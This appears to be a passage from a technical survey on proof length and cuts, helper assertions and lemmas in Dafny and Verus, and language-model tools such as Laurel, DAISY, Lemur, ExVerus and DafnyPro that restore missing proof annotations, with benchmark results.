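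A lemma shortens this proof to about ten steps. Let J(x) mean that for every y, I(y) implies I(y + 2ˣ). With J(x), the proof can go from I(y) to I(y + 2ˣ) in one step.

1. J(0) allows a jump of 1, which is the known implication.
2. J(x) implies J(x + 1), because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹.
3. Using this fact ten times gives J(10), which allows a jump of 1,024. Starting from I(0), that jump gives I(1024).

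The same trick works on J. Let K(x) mean that for every y, J(y) implies J(y + 2ˣ). Four doublings give K(4). K(4) and J(0) together imply J(16), and J(16) and I(0) together imply I(65,536).

Each new layer of lemmas adds another exponential. Pudlak gives a sequence of statements whose proofs with cuts grow polynomially in n, but without cuts the n-th statement needs at least as many lines as a tower of exponentials. For n from 1 to 5, the tower's values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth value has 19,729 digits. *Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) gives a valid inference that can be proved in a few pages. Aryal recounts that any proof of it in a standard cut-free system would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

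These results apply to SMT solvers because the solvers prove quantified statements by creating instances. According to Pudlak, the same bound applies to the number of instances in a Herbrand proof, a finite set of instances of the kind Herbrand's theorem guarantees. Buss's argument holds even if the proof uses quantifier-free intermediate facts. A solver learns new clauses as it searches, but it does not generate quantified statements such as J, so learning does not avoid the bound.

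Suppose an engineer limits Z3 to a fixed number of resource units, which Z3 uses to measure its own work. A limit that stops the solver long before it has created 1,024 instances may still let it create ten. The lemma that J(x) implies J(x + 1) would then make the failed proof succeed, although the original statement was provable without it.

### Shorter proofs and shorter searches

Ordinary proofs rarely come near these extremes. Aryal measured about 143,000 proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics, and found that 74% of the cuts inside them establish a fact that the proof uses only once. Removing such a cut moves its proof to the place that needs it, so the cut does not shorten anything. The savings from reusing lemmas across proofs are also modest, since copying each local lemma's proof into every place that uses it would roughly double the size of the median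 mathlib project. But some mathlib proofs consist of hundreds of nested cuts and would be more than 2³⁰⁰ times as large without them.

A helper that the proof uses only once can still save the solver a lot of searching. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the solver has five options at each, which gives 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly ten million. If a helper states the correct fact at the halfway point, the solver has two five-step searches of 3,125 sequences each, or 6,250 in total, although the written proof is one line longer. Z3 doesn't search this naively, but the calculation suggests why one assertion can matter so much more to a solver than to a reader of the finished proof.

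AI-written proofs seem weak in their choice of intermediate facts. Aryal also measured a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean mathematics. Of the proofs with at least ten steps, 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them. The figure was 13% for mathlib, whose contributors review and polish its proofs, and 26% for human research projects.

The AI-written proofs also achieved less of the shortening available from proving repeated pieces once, at 31% compared with 73% for mathlib. In proofs that called no automated tactics, the gap was smaller, at 55% versus 86%. The measure counts only exact repetition, so it excludes the benefit of a general lemma that a proof applies to several different cases.

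In Lean, an unnecessary claim makes a proof take longer to check but does not make the rest of it harder to find. In Dafny, the solver has to search for a proof of every assertion, and the assertion normally remains among the solver's facts until the end of the definition. If models also add unnecessary claims when they write Dafny, those claims could hinder verification more than they do in Lean.

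Software can also find useful lemmas once a proof exists. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, reverse Gentzen's procedure with an algorithm that takes a proof without cuts, compresses its terms and works out lemmas that achieve the compression. The new proof can be exponentially shorter. However, because the algorithm needs a finished proof as input, it cannot help when a search has failed to find one.

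### Five kinds of helper

Dafny accepts several kinds of help, and they differ in what the verifier checks and what the solver gains:

| Helper | What Dafny must prove | What the solver gains |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion (`assert`) | The fact holds at that point | The fact itself |
| Lemma call | The lemma's precondition holds for these arguments; Dafny checks the lemma's body separately | The lemma's postcondition for these arguments |
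| Calculation (`calc`) | Each line follows from the one before | The relation between the first line and the last |
| Loop invariant (`invariant`) | The property holds before the loop and after every pass | The property at the start of each pass and after the loop |
| Termination measure (`decreases`) | A quantity shrinks with each pass or recursive call and cannot shrink forever | No new fact, but a guarantee that the loop or recursion ends |

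A calculation is a tidy way to write a series of assertions. The standard library's proof that units are unique is the chain `unit1 == bop(unit1, unit2) == unit2`, with a reason for each step. According to Dafny's guide, this is more detail than the verifier needs, but it can make the proof easier to read and less sensitive to small changes.

When Dafny checks a caller of a lemma, it uses only the lemma's contract, as it does with a method. The call can also specify which instance of a general fact the solver should use. The guide describes two library lemmas stating that if x = y, then x × z = y × z. One states this for all numbers, and the other takes x, y and z as arguments. After an upgrade of Z3, a proof that relied on the general version began to fail. The developers replaced the general version with a call that named the three numbers, and the proof then succeeded reliably.

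A loop invariant guides the search but also changes the verification conditions themselves, so the A ∧ W argument does not cover it. In the set lemma, the verification condition is true even without the assertion, and a better solver could prove it. But if `i <= n` is missing from the summing loop, the exit condition is false and no solver could prove it. Adding an invariant is safe because Dafny also has to prove the start and pass conditions.

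Benchmarks of short programs may misrepresent how often engineers need each kind. In the industrial codebases that Mugnier and colleagues studied, loop invariants make up less than 0.5% of the lines, because large verification projects consist mostly of lemmas, which rarely contain loops.

One small program from DafnyBench, a benchmark of 782 verified Dafny programs on Hugging Face, combines three of the kinds. It adds y to x by counting up from x one unit at a time. The invariants are that i stays between 0 and y and that the result so far is x + i. The termination measure is y − i. Two assertions after the loop state that the result is x + y and that i = y. Both follow directly from the invariants once the loop has ended, so the solver probably does not need them.

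### Why induction needs help

Induction proves that a property holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for 0 and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. The principle applies to any property, but first-order logic cannot state "for any property" in a single formula. To use induction, a solver would have to choose the property, much like choosing a formula for a cut. Dafny tries some simple inductions automatically, but the engineer often has to write them out.

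Without induction, the solver can only unfold a recursive definition by replacing a call with the function's body. By default, Dafny allows two levels of unfolding in a fact it is trying to prove and one in a fact it is using. An example in Verus's documentation uses a recursive function to pick out the even numbers in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Proving that the result is [2, 4] requires raising the limit to six, one level for each element and one for the empty sequence at the end. No fixed limit is enough if the length of the sequence is unknown.

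In a typical example from University of Porto course notes, a recursive function `Sum` adds the first entry of a sequence to the sum of the rest. A method uses a loop to add up an array, adding each entry to the total of the entries before it. To verify one pass through the loop, Dafny needs the fact that Sum(s[..i]) + s[i] = Sum(s[..i+1]), where s[..i] means the first i entries. This is obvious to a person, but unfolding `Sum` takes entries off the front and does not reach the last one.

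The notes prove it with a recursive lemma. For s = [4, 7, 2] and i = 2, the claim is that Sum([4, 7]) + 2 = Sum([4, 7, 2]). Taking the 4 off both sides leaves Sum([7]) + 2 = Sum([7, 2]), which is the same claim for the shorter sequence [7, 2]. The lemma calls itself on that sequence to prove the shorter claim, and the loop calls the lemma on every pass. Two of the lemma's five assertions only relate a slice of a slice to a single slice of the original sequence, the kind of obvious fact that Dafny omits by design.

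A recursive call gives the solver the lemma's postcondition before Dafny has finished proving the lemma. Without a further check, this would allow circular proofs:

```
lemma Anything()
  ensures 1 == 2
{
  Anything();
}
```

The call supplies 1 = 2, which is what the lemma has to prove, but Dafny rejects the lemma because it cannot show that the recursion ends. `LemmaCardinalityOfSet` passes this check because each recursive call works on a shorter sequence. The proof for [3, 5, 3] relies on the one for [3, 5], which relies on the one for [3], which relies on the one for the empty sequence. Dafny proves that last case without a recursive call.

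The check also applies to a lemma that uses a loop for its induction. Lecture slides from Purdue University give an example with an array of non-negative numbers in which each entry is at most one smaller than the entry before it. If the entry at position j is 3, the next zero must be at least three positions away, so a program looking for a zero can skip ahead. The lemma proves this with a loop that steps through the array and an invariant that limits how far the entries can have fallen. If Dafny allowed the loop to run forever, the lemma could "prove" anything, because execution would never reach the end, where the postcondition has to hold.

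## How does a model find a missing assertion?

Adding a missing assertion requires working out what it should state and where it should go. Laurel determines the location by conventional program analysis and uses a language model only for the content.

Mugnier and colleagues explain the method with a lemma from Cedar, an authorization language used by AWS. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

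```
lemma ParseDigitsAndDot(s1: string, s2: string)
  requires |s1| > 0
  requires forall i | 0 <= i < |s1| :: '0' <= s1[i] <= '9'
  ensures ParseDecStr(s1 + "." + s2).value.0 == s1 &&
          ParseDecStr(s1 + "." + s2).value.1 == "." + s2
{
  if |s1| == 1 {
    assert ParseDecStr("." + s2).None?;
  } else {
    ParseDigitsAndDot(s1[1..], s2);
  }
}
```

The function `ParseDecStr` splits off the digits at the start of a string, so "123.456" gives "123" and ".456". The lemma states that this works for any digits followed by a dot and any other text. Its proof is by induction on the number of digits. For "123.456", the recursive call establishes the result for "23.456", and only the leading 1 remains to be dealt with. Dafny still cannot prove the postcondition until someone adds this line after the recursive call:

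```
assert s1 + "." + s2 == [s1[0]] + (s1[1..] + "." + s2);
```

In the example, the line states that "123.456" is "1" followed by "23.456". As with the set lemma, the solver needs the line to connect the goal to the recursive call.

Simply asking a model for the line did not work well. Given the lemma and the error message, GPT-4o suggested asserting that every character of `s1` is a digit, that its first character is a digit, and that `s2` is not empty. The first two follow directly from the precondition, and the third may be false. The model also put all three in the wrong place.

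### From the error message to a placeholder

Dafny's error message identifies the postcondition that failed and the branch on which it failed, here the `else` branch. To turn this into a location for the assertion, Laurel represents the lemma as a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of statements, and the edges show which block can run after which. A lemma call becomes an assumption of the called lemma's postcondition, and the postconditions to be proved become assertions in the last block. Laurel then applies three rules:

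- The placeholder goes as close as possible before the failed check, where it has the most influence on the solver.
- If an earlier block adds assumptions or local variables, the end of that block is also a candidate, because an assertion there can use them.
- If the error message identifies a failing branch, only locations inside that branch remain.

For `ParseDigitsAndDot`, this leaves the end of the `else` branch, just after the recursive call.

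Branch information matters more when a lemma has several branches. Another lemma states that the union of two sets, xs and ys, is at least as large as either set. Its proof picks an element y of ys. If y is also in xs, the proof removes it from both sets, names the results xr and yr, and calls the lemma on them. The missing assertion, `xr + yr == xs + ys - {y}`, makes sense only inside that branch because xr and yr do not exist anywhere else. The branch information narrows Laurel's candidate locations from three to the correct one.

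Laurel writes a placeholder at the chosen location, and the model fills it in. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool, dafny-annotator, that works in the opposite order. The model first proposes annotations, and the tool then looks for a place where Dafny can prove them.

### Finding similar proofs

The model needs more than a location to work out what to write, so Laurel adds six assertions from the same codebase to the prompt, each with its surrounding lemma, on the assumption that similar proofs tend to need similar assertions. A codebase may contain hundreds of assertions, so Laurel needs a measure of proof similarity to choose among them.

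The measure is a variant of edit distance, which normally counts the changes needed to turn one string into another. Laurel's version produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. For two sequences a and b, with n and m items, it fills in a table D that starts with zeros along its edges:

```
D[i][j]  =  max( D[i-1][j],  D[i][j-1],  D[i-1][j-1] + sim(a[i], b[j]) )

score    =  D[n][m] / max(n, m)
```

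At each step, the calculation either skips an item in one sequence or matches two items and adds their similarity to the total. It keeps the option with the highest total. Matched items must appear in the same order in both sequences.

The method is hierarchical because it uses the same calculation twice. It first compares two lines as sequences of tokens, such as names, brackets and operators. Any two names count as equal, and every other token equals only itself. It then compares two proofs as sequences of lines, using the line scores for `sim`.

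Here are three lines from `ParseDigitsAndDot` and the two corresponding lines from another Cedar lemma, `CountDCLast`:

```
if |s1| == 1 {                              if |s| == 0 {
assert ParseDecStr("." + s2).None?;
} else {                                    } else {
```

The two `if` lines have seven tokens each and differ only in the number, so they score 6/7, or about 0.86. The `else` lines are identical and score 1. The best match skips the assertion, so the fragments score (0.86 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.62.

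Laurel compares whole lemmas in this way, without needing a parser for Dafny. Because all names count as equal, it can pair lemmas about unrelated functions if their proofs have the same shape. `CountDCLast` is one of the lemmas it selects for `ParseDigitsAndDot`, and it contains this assertion:

```
assert wrapNumSegs(s) + [DC] ==
       wrapNumSegs([s[0]]) + (wrapNumSegs(s[1..]) + [DC]);
```

Like the missing assertion, the example in the prompt separates the first element of a sequence from the rest and keeps the ending attached to the rest. With this example, GPT-4o produced the correct assertion for `ParseDigitsAndDot`.

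Laurel requests all ten of its attempts from the model at once, at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes the answers vary.

### The results on DafnyGym

Mugnier and colleagues tested Laurel on DafnyGym, a benchmark they built from three codebases maintained by Amazon engineers: Dafny's standard library, the Dafny specification of Cedar, and DafnyVMC, a library of random-sampling algorithms. They deleted assertions one at a time and kept a case only if the lemma then failed to verify. This gave 145 assertions, with 58 from the standard library, 54 from Cedar and 33 from DafnyVMC. Half of the lemmas are longer than 18 lines.

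Many of the deleted assertions were unnecessary. Some probably make a proof less fragile, but engineers also try out assertions while debugging and forget to remove them.

A case counted as solved if any of ten attempts made the lemma verify, even if the new assertion differed from the original. All the results are for GPT-4o, which came out in 2024:

| What the model received | Assertions recovered |
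|---|---|
| The lemma | 6.2% |
| The lemma and Dafny's error message | about 15% |
| The lemma, then the new error message after a failed attempt | 29.6% |
| The lemma with a placeholder and the error message | 26.2% |
| The lemma with a placeholder | 34.4% |
| The lemma and six similar examples, without a placeholder | 46.8% |
| The lemma with a placeholder and six random examples | 51.7% |
| The lemma with a placeholder and six similar examples | 56.6% |

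The full system recovered 82 of the 145 assertions, about 40% of the 145 on the first attempt.

The placeholder alone raised the success rate from 6.2% to 34.4%. Without it, the model often put its assertion several lines away from the original, or tried to change the precondition or postcondition instead. The error message helped when there was no placeholder but lowered the success rate when there was one. Mugnier and colleagues found that the message tended to make the model repeat the failed specification as its assertion.

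Examples added another 22 percentage points, mostly because they came from the same codebase. Six random examples raised the rate from 34.4% to 51.7%, and choosing similar ones added only five points, or seven assertions. Two standard measures of text similarity, neural embeddings (55%) and a method based on word frequencies (53.6%), did nearly as well as Laurel's own. The experiments were too expensive to repeat, so differences this small could be due to chance. That makes the evidence for Laurel's particular measure weak, though the evidence for including examples is strong.

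Cedar benefited most from examples. Its lemmas use many functions that exist only in that project, and the model recovered 16.6% of Cedar's assertions with a placeholder alone. Any set of examples raised that figure by at least 30 percentage points.

Some of the examples come very close to giving away the answer. One prompt that Mugnier and colleagues print in full asks for an assertion in `LemmaMinOfConcat`, which is about the minimum of two sequences joined together. Among the six examples is `LemmaMaxOfConcat`, the same lemma for the maximum, along with its assertion:

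```
assert xs[1..] + ys == (xs + ys)[1..];
```

The same line would very probably complete the proof for the minimum. A tool that finds such a line would be useful to an engineer working on a mature library, where the answer is often already in the code. A new project has fewer examples to copy from. On a sample of 13 cases, Laurel's success rate rose gradually as the share of the codebase's assertions available to it went from 25% to 100%.

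### Why some assertions were not found

Two kinds of failure were especially common. In the first, the assertion needs a function that the prompt does not mention. For example, one Cedar lemma about arithmetic needs `inferArith2`, which appears nowhere else in the lemma. Cedar has `inferArith1` for operators with one argument and `inferArith2` for operators with two. GPT-4o worked out the naming pattern from the examples but wrote `inferArith`, which does not exist.

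*KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the references between functions, types and lemmas in a Verus project. It follows the references from the target function for up to three steps and adds the definitions it finds to the prompt. It also runs a separate search for lemmas that might help.

In the second kind of failure, a function appears too often in the prompt. A standard library lemma states that flattening two joined lists of sequences gives the same result as flattening each list and joining the results. The proof needs the assertion `xs + ys == ys` for the case where `xs` is empty. `Flatten` appears nine times in the lemma, and GPT-4o used it in every assertion it proposed, although the correct assertion does not contain it.

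### When more than one assertion is missing

Laurel is designed for proofs that need only one more assertion, but *DAISY* (Silva, Mendes and Martins, 2025; revised November 2026) can add several. DAISY also starts by finding locations for assertions, but it can use a language model for this as well as Dafny's error messages. The model then proposes up to ten assertions for each location, and DAISY tests them with the verifier.

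A short program that sorts an array shows why the error message may not be enough:

```
method testRawsort() {
  var a: array<T> := new T[] [3, 5, 1];
  // location chosen by the model
  rawsort(a);
  // location chosen from the error message
  assert a[..] == [1, 3, 5];
}
```

The last line fails, so a rule that stays close to the failure puts the placeholder just before that line. But by then `rawsort` has already changed the array. The assertion has to come before the call to `rawsort`, where it can describe the array's original contents. The model chose that location, presumably because it could take the whole program into account. DAISY can combine the two methods by trying the locations from both.

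To test the system, Silva and colleagues removed assertions from DafnyBench programs and kept only the cases in which verification then failed. This left 448 programs with one, two or all of their assertions missing. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models they selected in January 2026:

| How DAISY chose the locations | One assertion missing | Two missing |
|---|---|---|
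| From error messages | 75.4% | 6.0% |
| With the model | 78.0% | 33.2% |
| With both | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Original locations supplied | 91.1% | 65.2% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, DAISY verified 67.4% of the programs missing one assertion and 14.1% of those missing two when it combined both methods. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of DAISY verified 63.2% of programs missing one assertion and 31.7% of those missing several. That test used a different set of 506 programs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

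The combined method has an advantage partly because it tries more locations. With Haiku, it found at least one valid location, meaning one where the original assertion would make the program verify, in 80% of cases. The best method based on error messages did so in 72% of cases, and the model alone in 61%.

The success rate falls from 86% with one missing assertion to 36% with two. If finding each assertion were independent, the rate for two would be 74% (0.86 × 0.86). Silva and colleagues conclude that missing assertions often depend on each other. DAISY also tests only some combinations of its proposals, because ten candidates for each of two locations already give 100 pairs.

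Finding the locations accounts for part of the drop. With the original locations supplied, the same calculation predicts 0.911 × 0.911 = 83% and the actual figure is 65%, so the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 18. Some of the remaining gap may arise because programs that need two assertions are probably harder to verify in the first place.

Running Haiku with combined localization once over all 448 programs cost an estimated $2.80, or about 0.6 cents per program. Opus costs roughly five times as much, or about three cents per program. Asking Haiku to rewrite each program ten times would have cost about $20. These estimates leave out the time spent running Dafny.

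Random examples made almost no difference to DAISY, which also helps to explain why they were so useful to Laurel. With one assertion missing and the original locations supplied, Haiku verified 59.3% of programs without examples, 59.7% with random ones and about 70% with relevant ones. Laurel's random examples came from the same project as the target lemma, so they could show the model that project's functions and conventions. DafnyBench is a collection of mostly small, separate programs, so a random example probably has little to do with the target.

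### Different assertions can complete the same proof

A correct repair does not have to match the one a person wrote. In `ParseDigitsAndDot`, the original assertion describes the whole string as its first character followed by the rest. An engineer could instead describe what remains after removing that character:

```
assert (s1 + "." + s2)[1..] == s1[1..] + "." + s2;
```

This also connects the string in the goal to the one in the recursive call, and would probably be enough for Dafny.

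The location can vary too. When Silva and colleagues moved the original assertions, some worked in as many as 25 places, and the places where a single assertion worked could be more than 40 lines apart. A test that measured only the distance from the original line would count many good locations as errors. DAISY's repairs often differed from the originals in content as well as location. Opus made 21.4% of the programs verify even when every assertion had been removed, although this part of the test had only 28 programs.

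Dafny also rejected some assertions that were nearly right. In one case, the model correctly proposed `c <= x`, but Dafny could prove it only with `by { reveal A; }` added, which makes a hidden fact named A available. In other cases, a constant was off by one. The model also did poorly on simple equations about slices, such as `r == r[..k] + r[k..]`, and often produced a complicated argument about multisets (collections that may contain repeated elements) instead.

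When one assertion was missing, Opus failed on 9% of the programs if DAISY supplied the original location and on 14% if DAISY had to find the location itself. So with this model, from late 2025, writing a single missing assertion was already a larger problem than finding its location.

### Inventing a lemma

A helper lemma is harder to propose than an assertion because it has to state all the conditions it depends on and usually needs its own proof. An assertion can rely on everything known at its location.

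Silva, Mendes and Ferreira (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Boost Dafny's Developers Productivity*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. Their example method counts the elements two sorted arrays have in common. It keeps a position m in array `a` and a position n in array `b`. If a[m] equals b[n], it adds one to the count and moves both positions forward. Otherwise, it skips the smaller element. Dafny could not prove the invariant that the count so far plus the number of common elements still to come equals the final answer.

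GPT-4 Turbo proposed three lemmas, one for each case, and put the calls to them in the right places. The method verified after the researchers corrected one postcondition by hand, but only because they used the lemmas as axioms, which Dafny accepts without proof.

The lemmas could not be proved because they lacked necessary preconditions. One states that skipping a[m] never changes the number of common elements still to come. If both arrays are [1] and m and n are 0, the arrays have one common element before the skip and none after it, so the lemma is false. It needs the precondition a[m] < b[n], which the method could have satisfied because it calls the lemma only in the branch where that condition holds.

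A false lemma left as an axiom is as dangerous as `assume false`, and Dafny can use the one in the example above to prove 1 = 0. The verifier therefore also has to check a proof of every proposed lemma.

GPT-4 Turbo did worse at writing these proofs. Many of its attempts contained syntax errors, and its best result came when the prompt included a complete proof of a similar lemma. It did better on the well-known fact that if p divides both x and y, then p also divides x + y. It found the right argument, but someone had to correct the Dafny code before the proof verified.

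Newer models can verify more programs when they are allowed to add lemmas. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 with a repair loop to restore the missing proof annotations in DafnyBench. The model verified 88.9% of the programs when it could add only annotations and 92.0% when it could also add helper lemmas.

### What the tests leave out

DafnyGym and DAISY's benchmark both start with verified programs and remove part of the proof, so each lemma is known to be true and provable in Dafny with suitable assertions. An engineer whose lemma fails to verify knows neither of these things, and ten rejected proposals do not show whether the lemma is false or just hard to prove.

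Most of the original proof is also still in place. In `ParseDigitsAndDot`, someone had already decided to use induction, separated the one-digit case and written the recursive call, so the model only had to add one line to a proof designed around that line. The 56.6% success rate therefore does not estimate how often a model could prove a new lemma from its statement alone. Mugnier and colleagues consider their test more representative of repairing fragile proofs than of writing new ones. For example, a proof that once worked can break when the solver changes.

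Liu and colleagues tested KVerus on the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust. KVerus produced proofs for 23 functions that nobody had verified before, along with six new lemmas, and the kernel's developers accepted them into the project. Some of the specifications were wrong, and people had to repair them. A benchmark made by removing lines from finished proofs contains no wrong specifications unless someone adds them.

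The models in these tests are also no longer the strongest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reported results for newer models on the full DafnyBench. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 restored the missing annotations in 54.6% of the programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68.5%. Gemini's score rose to 92.7% when it could revise its work in response to Dafny's errors. These scores are not comparable to DAISY's, because DAISY's test excludes programs that need no annotations, which make up about a quarter of DafnyBench according to Mugnier and colleagues.

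## What does the verifier's feedback add?

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on DafnyBench when it could revise its work, for two possible reasons. A repair loop gives the model more attempts and information about why earlier ones failed. Independent sampling, which Laurel uses, provides only the extra attempts. Most published results do not separate the two effects, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the feedback.

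### Lemur's rules

Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2024), in *LEMUR*, describe the loop as a set of formal rules. Their verifier checks whether a property always holds at a given line of a program, and it answers true, false or unknown. It can also take an assumption, a condition that ends any run that violates it. Their example is a C program:

```
uint32_t x = 0;
while (rand()) {
  x += 4;
  assert(x != 30);
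}
```

The assertion holds because x is always a multiple of 4 and 30 is not. (When x overflows, it returns to 0, which is also a multiple of 4.) Even so, 19 of the 24 tools in a 2023 verification competition failed on a similar program. If the verifier answers "unknown", Lemur can proceed like this:

1. **Propose.** The model suggests that x is even at the start of each pass. Lemur adds this as an assumption and runs the verifier again. The suggestion is true but too weak, since 26 is even and one more pass would turn it into 30. The answer is still "unknown".
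2. **Repair.** Lemur asks the model for something stronger, and the model suggests that x is a multiple of 4. With this assumption, the verifier proves the assertion.
3. **Decide.** The assumption becomes the new goal, and the verifier must now prove it without help. This is easier than the original problem, because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another one.

Lemur runs the two queries of the cut rule in reverse order. It first checks whether the helper would be enough to prove the goal and only then checks whether the helper is true, so it spends no time proving facts that don't help.

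The second check is essential. Suppose the model had suggested that x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Since x starts at 0, this assumption would end every run before it reached the assertion, and the verifier would report the assertion as proved. But when the verifier tried to prove the suggestion itself, it would find that the suggestion is false. Lemur would then ask the model to correct it or go back and try another suggestion.

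A suggested condition that is only sometimes true can still be useful. If the condition's truth at some line never changes during a run, the verifier can prove the property separately for runs where the condition is true and runs where it is false.

By the soundness theorem, the property holds in every run if the rules end in "success" and fails in at least one run if they end in "fail". The proof assumes that the verifier's "true" and "false" answers are correct but makes no assumptions about the model. The theorem does not guarantee that the rules will reach either result. To ensure that the procedure stops, Wu and colleagues limit the number of suggestions for each goal and require each new goal to be on an earlier line than the one it supports. With these limits, the procedure may end with "unknown".

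Lemur with GPT-4 verified 25 of 47 short C programs that two leading verifiers had failed to verify in ten minutes. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it verified 14. Each of the two verifiers alone verified one when given 15 minutes. On 133 programs with a single loop, Lemur with GPT-4 solved 107, compared with 68 for its verifier alone. It needed about five suggestions per solved program on average, but one program took 177.

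### What an error message leaves out

Lemur's request to the model depends on the verifier's answer. If the verifier finds that a suggestion is false, Lemur asks the model to correct it. If the answer is "unknown", Lemur asks the model to strengthen the suggestion. Dafny's and Verus's error messages usually do not distinguish between these two cases.

A counterexample with specific values would give the model more information than the error message does. For the summing loop without `invariant i <= n`, the model learns from the error message only that the postcondition might not hold. A counterexample with n = 3 and i = 5 shows that i has gone past n, which suggests the missing invariant.

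AutoVerus, an early repair system for Verus, adds expert advice to its prompts to compensate for vague error messages. It has a specialised prompt for each type of error. For a possible overflow, the prompt instructs the model to write loop invariants that bound every variable in the expression. When Verus reports several types of error at once, AutoVerus and a later system, VeruSAGE, each choose one using a fixed priority list.

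*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order in which errors are repaired can decide whether the repair succeeds. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in 64-bit machine arithmetic. Verus reports that the sum may overflow and that an invariant may fail at the end of the loop body. VeruSAGE's fixed list puts the overflow first, and the program is still unverified after five rounds. Starting with the invariant leads to a complete proof in five rounds, because the relation between the sum and i also helps to rule out an overflow. No fixed list would have produced this sequence of repairs, because Verus reports the same pair of error types three times, and the successful run has to repair the assertion the first two times and the overflow the third.

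A selector trained on the outcomes of recorded repairs raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194 when tested on 1,270 other recorded repairs. A different order rescued only 15 failed repairs in the recordings, so most failures had some other cause, and even a perfect selector would have reached only 200.

ExVerus, the system that Yang and colleagues built, gives the model counterexamples. Verus's own query for their maximum-finding function produced nothing usable, so ExVerus has the language model write a much smaller one:

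1. The model writes a short script for Z3 that covers only the failed check. The script uses the program's own variable names and may simplify the problem, for example by assuming that the vector has two elements.
2. Z3 solves the script and returns specific values. For the maximum-finding function, both elements are −1, i is 1 and `max` is 0.
3. If the failed check is a loop invariant, ExVerus tests the values. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to these values and has Verus check the invariants before and after the body. When the error is at the end of the loop, the values should pass the first check and fail the second.
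4. The model judges whether a real run could reach these values. If so, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing. If not, it is too weak.
5. The model writes several revisions. For invariant errors, ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples.

In the example, a correct program would have a maximum of −1 at this point, so the state with `max` equal to 0 is unreachable. This suggests that the invariants are too weak. The fourth step makes a distinction similar to Lemur's between "false" and "unknown", but relies on the model's judgement. Verus still checks the final result, so a mistake in any step can only waste a round.

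The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain loop gives the model its failed code and Verus's error message.

| Benchmark | Programs | AutoVerus | Plain loop | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench programs translated to Verus | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| HumanEval programs in Verus | 68 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| LeetCode programs in Verus | 28 | 14.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

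ExVerus solves eight more programs than the plain loop on HumanEval, seven more on VerusBench and one more on LeetCode. It also solves 38% more programs than AutoVerus on average across models and benchmarks. The plain loop is the better baseline because AutoVerus was designed around an older version of Verus, does worse on the current one, and never beats the plain loop with this model.

Showing the model a counterexample doesn't seem to be enough. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that asked the model to fix the proof directly from the counterexamples, without testing them, choosing a type of repair or selecting among revisions. On VerusBench it scored 84.9% with Sonnet, barely above the plain loop, and it did slightly worse than the plain loop with two of the other four models. Most of the gain came from the three omitted steps. However, the full system writes five revisions in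 a round, so some of the gain may come from more attempts.

### Pruning and hints

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) handles some of Dafny's feedback without going back to the model. Language models often add loop invariants that the proof does not need. If Dafny cannot prove one, the whole program fails verification, and a system that sends every error back to the model may use several attempts trying to repair an invariant it could have deleted.

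In one of their examples, a method looks for the first element of an array, from position `x` onwards, that is larger than everything before `x`. If the loop ends without finding one, the method then sets `p` to the last position. The model added an invariant that `p` already has this value when `i` reaches the end of the array, which is false because `p` is still 0 at that point. The other invariants are correct and enough to prove the postcondition.

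DafnyPro's pruner deletes the invariants that Dafny cannot prove and runs Dafny again. It repeats this until the program verifies or Dafny reports that the postcondition does not follow from the remaining invariants. In the second case, it restores the deleted invariants, since the proof may need a corrected version of one of them.

According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, repaired solutions tend to be much longer than handwritten ones because each repair round adds assertions and proof steps. These extra facts can slow the solver down. DafnyPro's pruning removes only invariants, so it leaves the added assertions and proof steps in place.

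DafnyPro also gives the model eight general hints, which an expert wrote. One is for loops whose invariants describe the first i elements of an array, `a[..i]`, when the postcondition describes the whole array, `a[..]`. It recommends adding this line after the loop:

```
assert a[..a.Length] == a[..];
```

The line states another obvious fact that Dafny's developers decided not to build in. Another hint is to assert `arr[..i+1] == arr[..i] + [arr[i]]` inside a loop, which helps with recursive functions such as `Sum`. Others cover termination when a recursive method accepts negative numbers, and invariants that fail because a variable has the wrong starting value. Dafny programs often need such help. In the dataset behind *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, 56% needed helper assertions or lemmas in addition to contracts and loop invariants.

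With ten attempts per program, DafnyPro verified 86.2% of DafnyBench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The same model scored about 69% in a plain loop. Banerjee and colleagues break the difference down as follows:

- Hints added 10.0 percentage points.
- Repairs to the benchmark added 3.6 points. The tool that had stripped the annotations sometimes left half an invariant behind, so 70 of the 782 files did not compile.
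- Pruning added 3.2 points.

General knowledge about Dafny therefore contributes the most, and an error message about one program does not contain it. Hints mattered even more on 132 Dafny programs derived from HumanEval, where they added 34 points and pruning added 12.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 31,000 examples from the larger models' attempts. Given five attempts per program, the two small models verified 68% and 70% of 197 programs held out from training.

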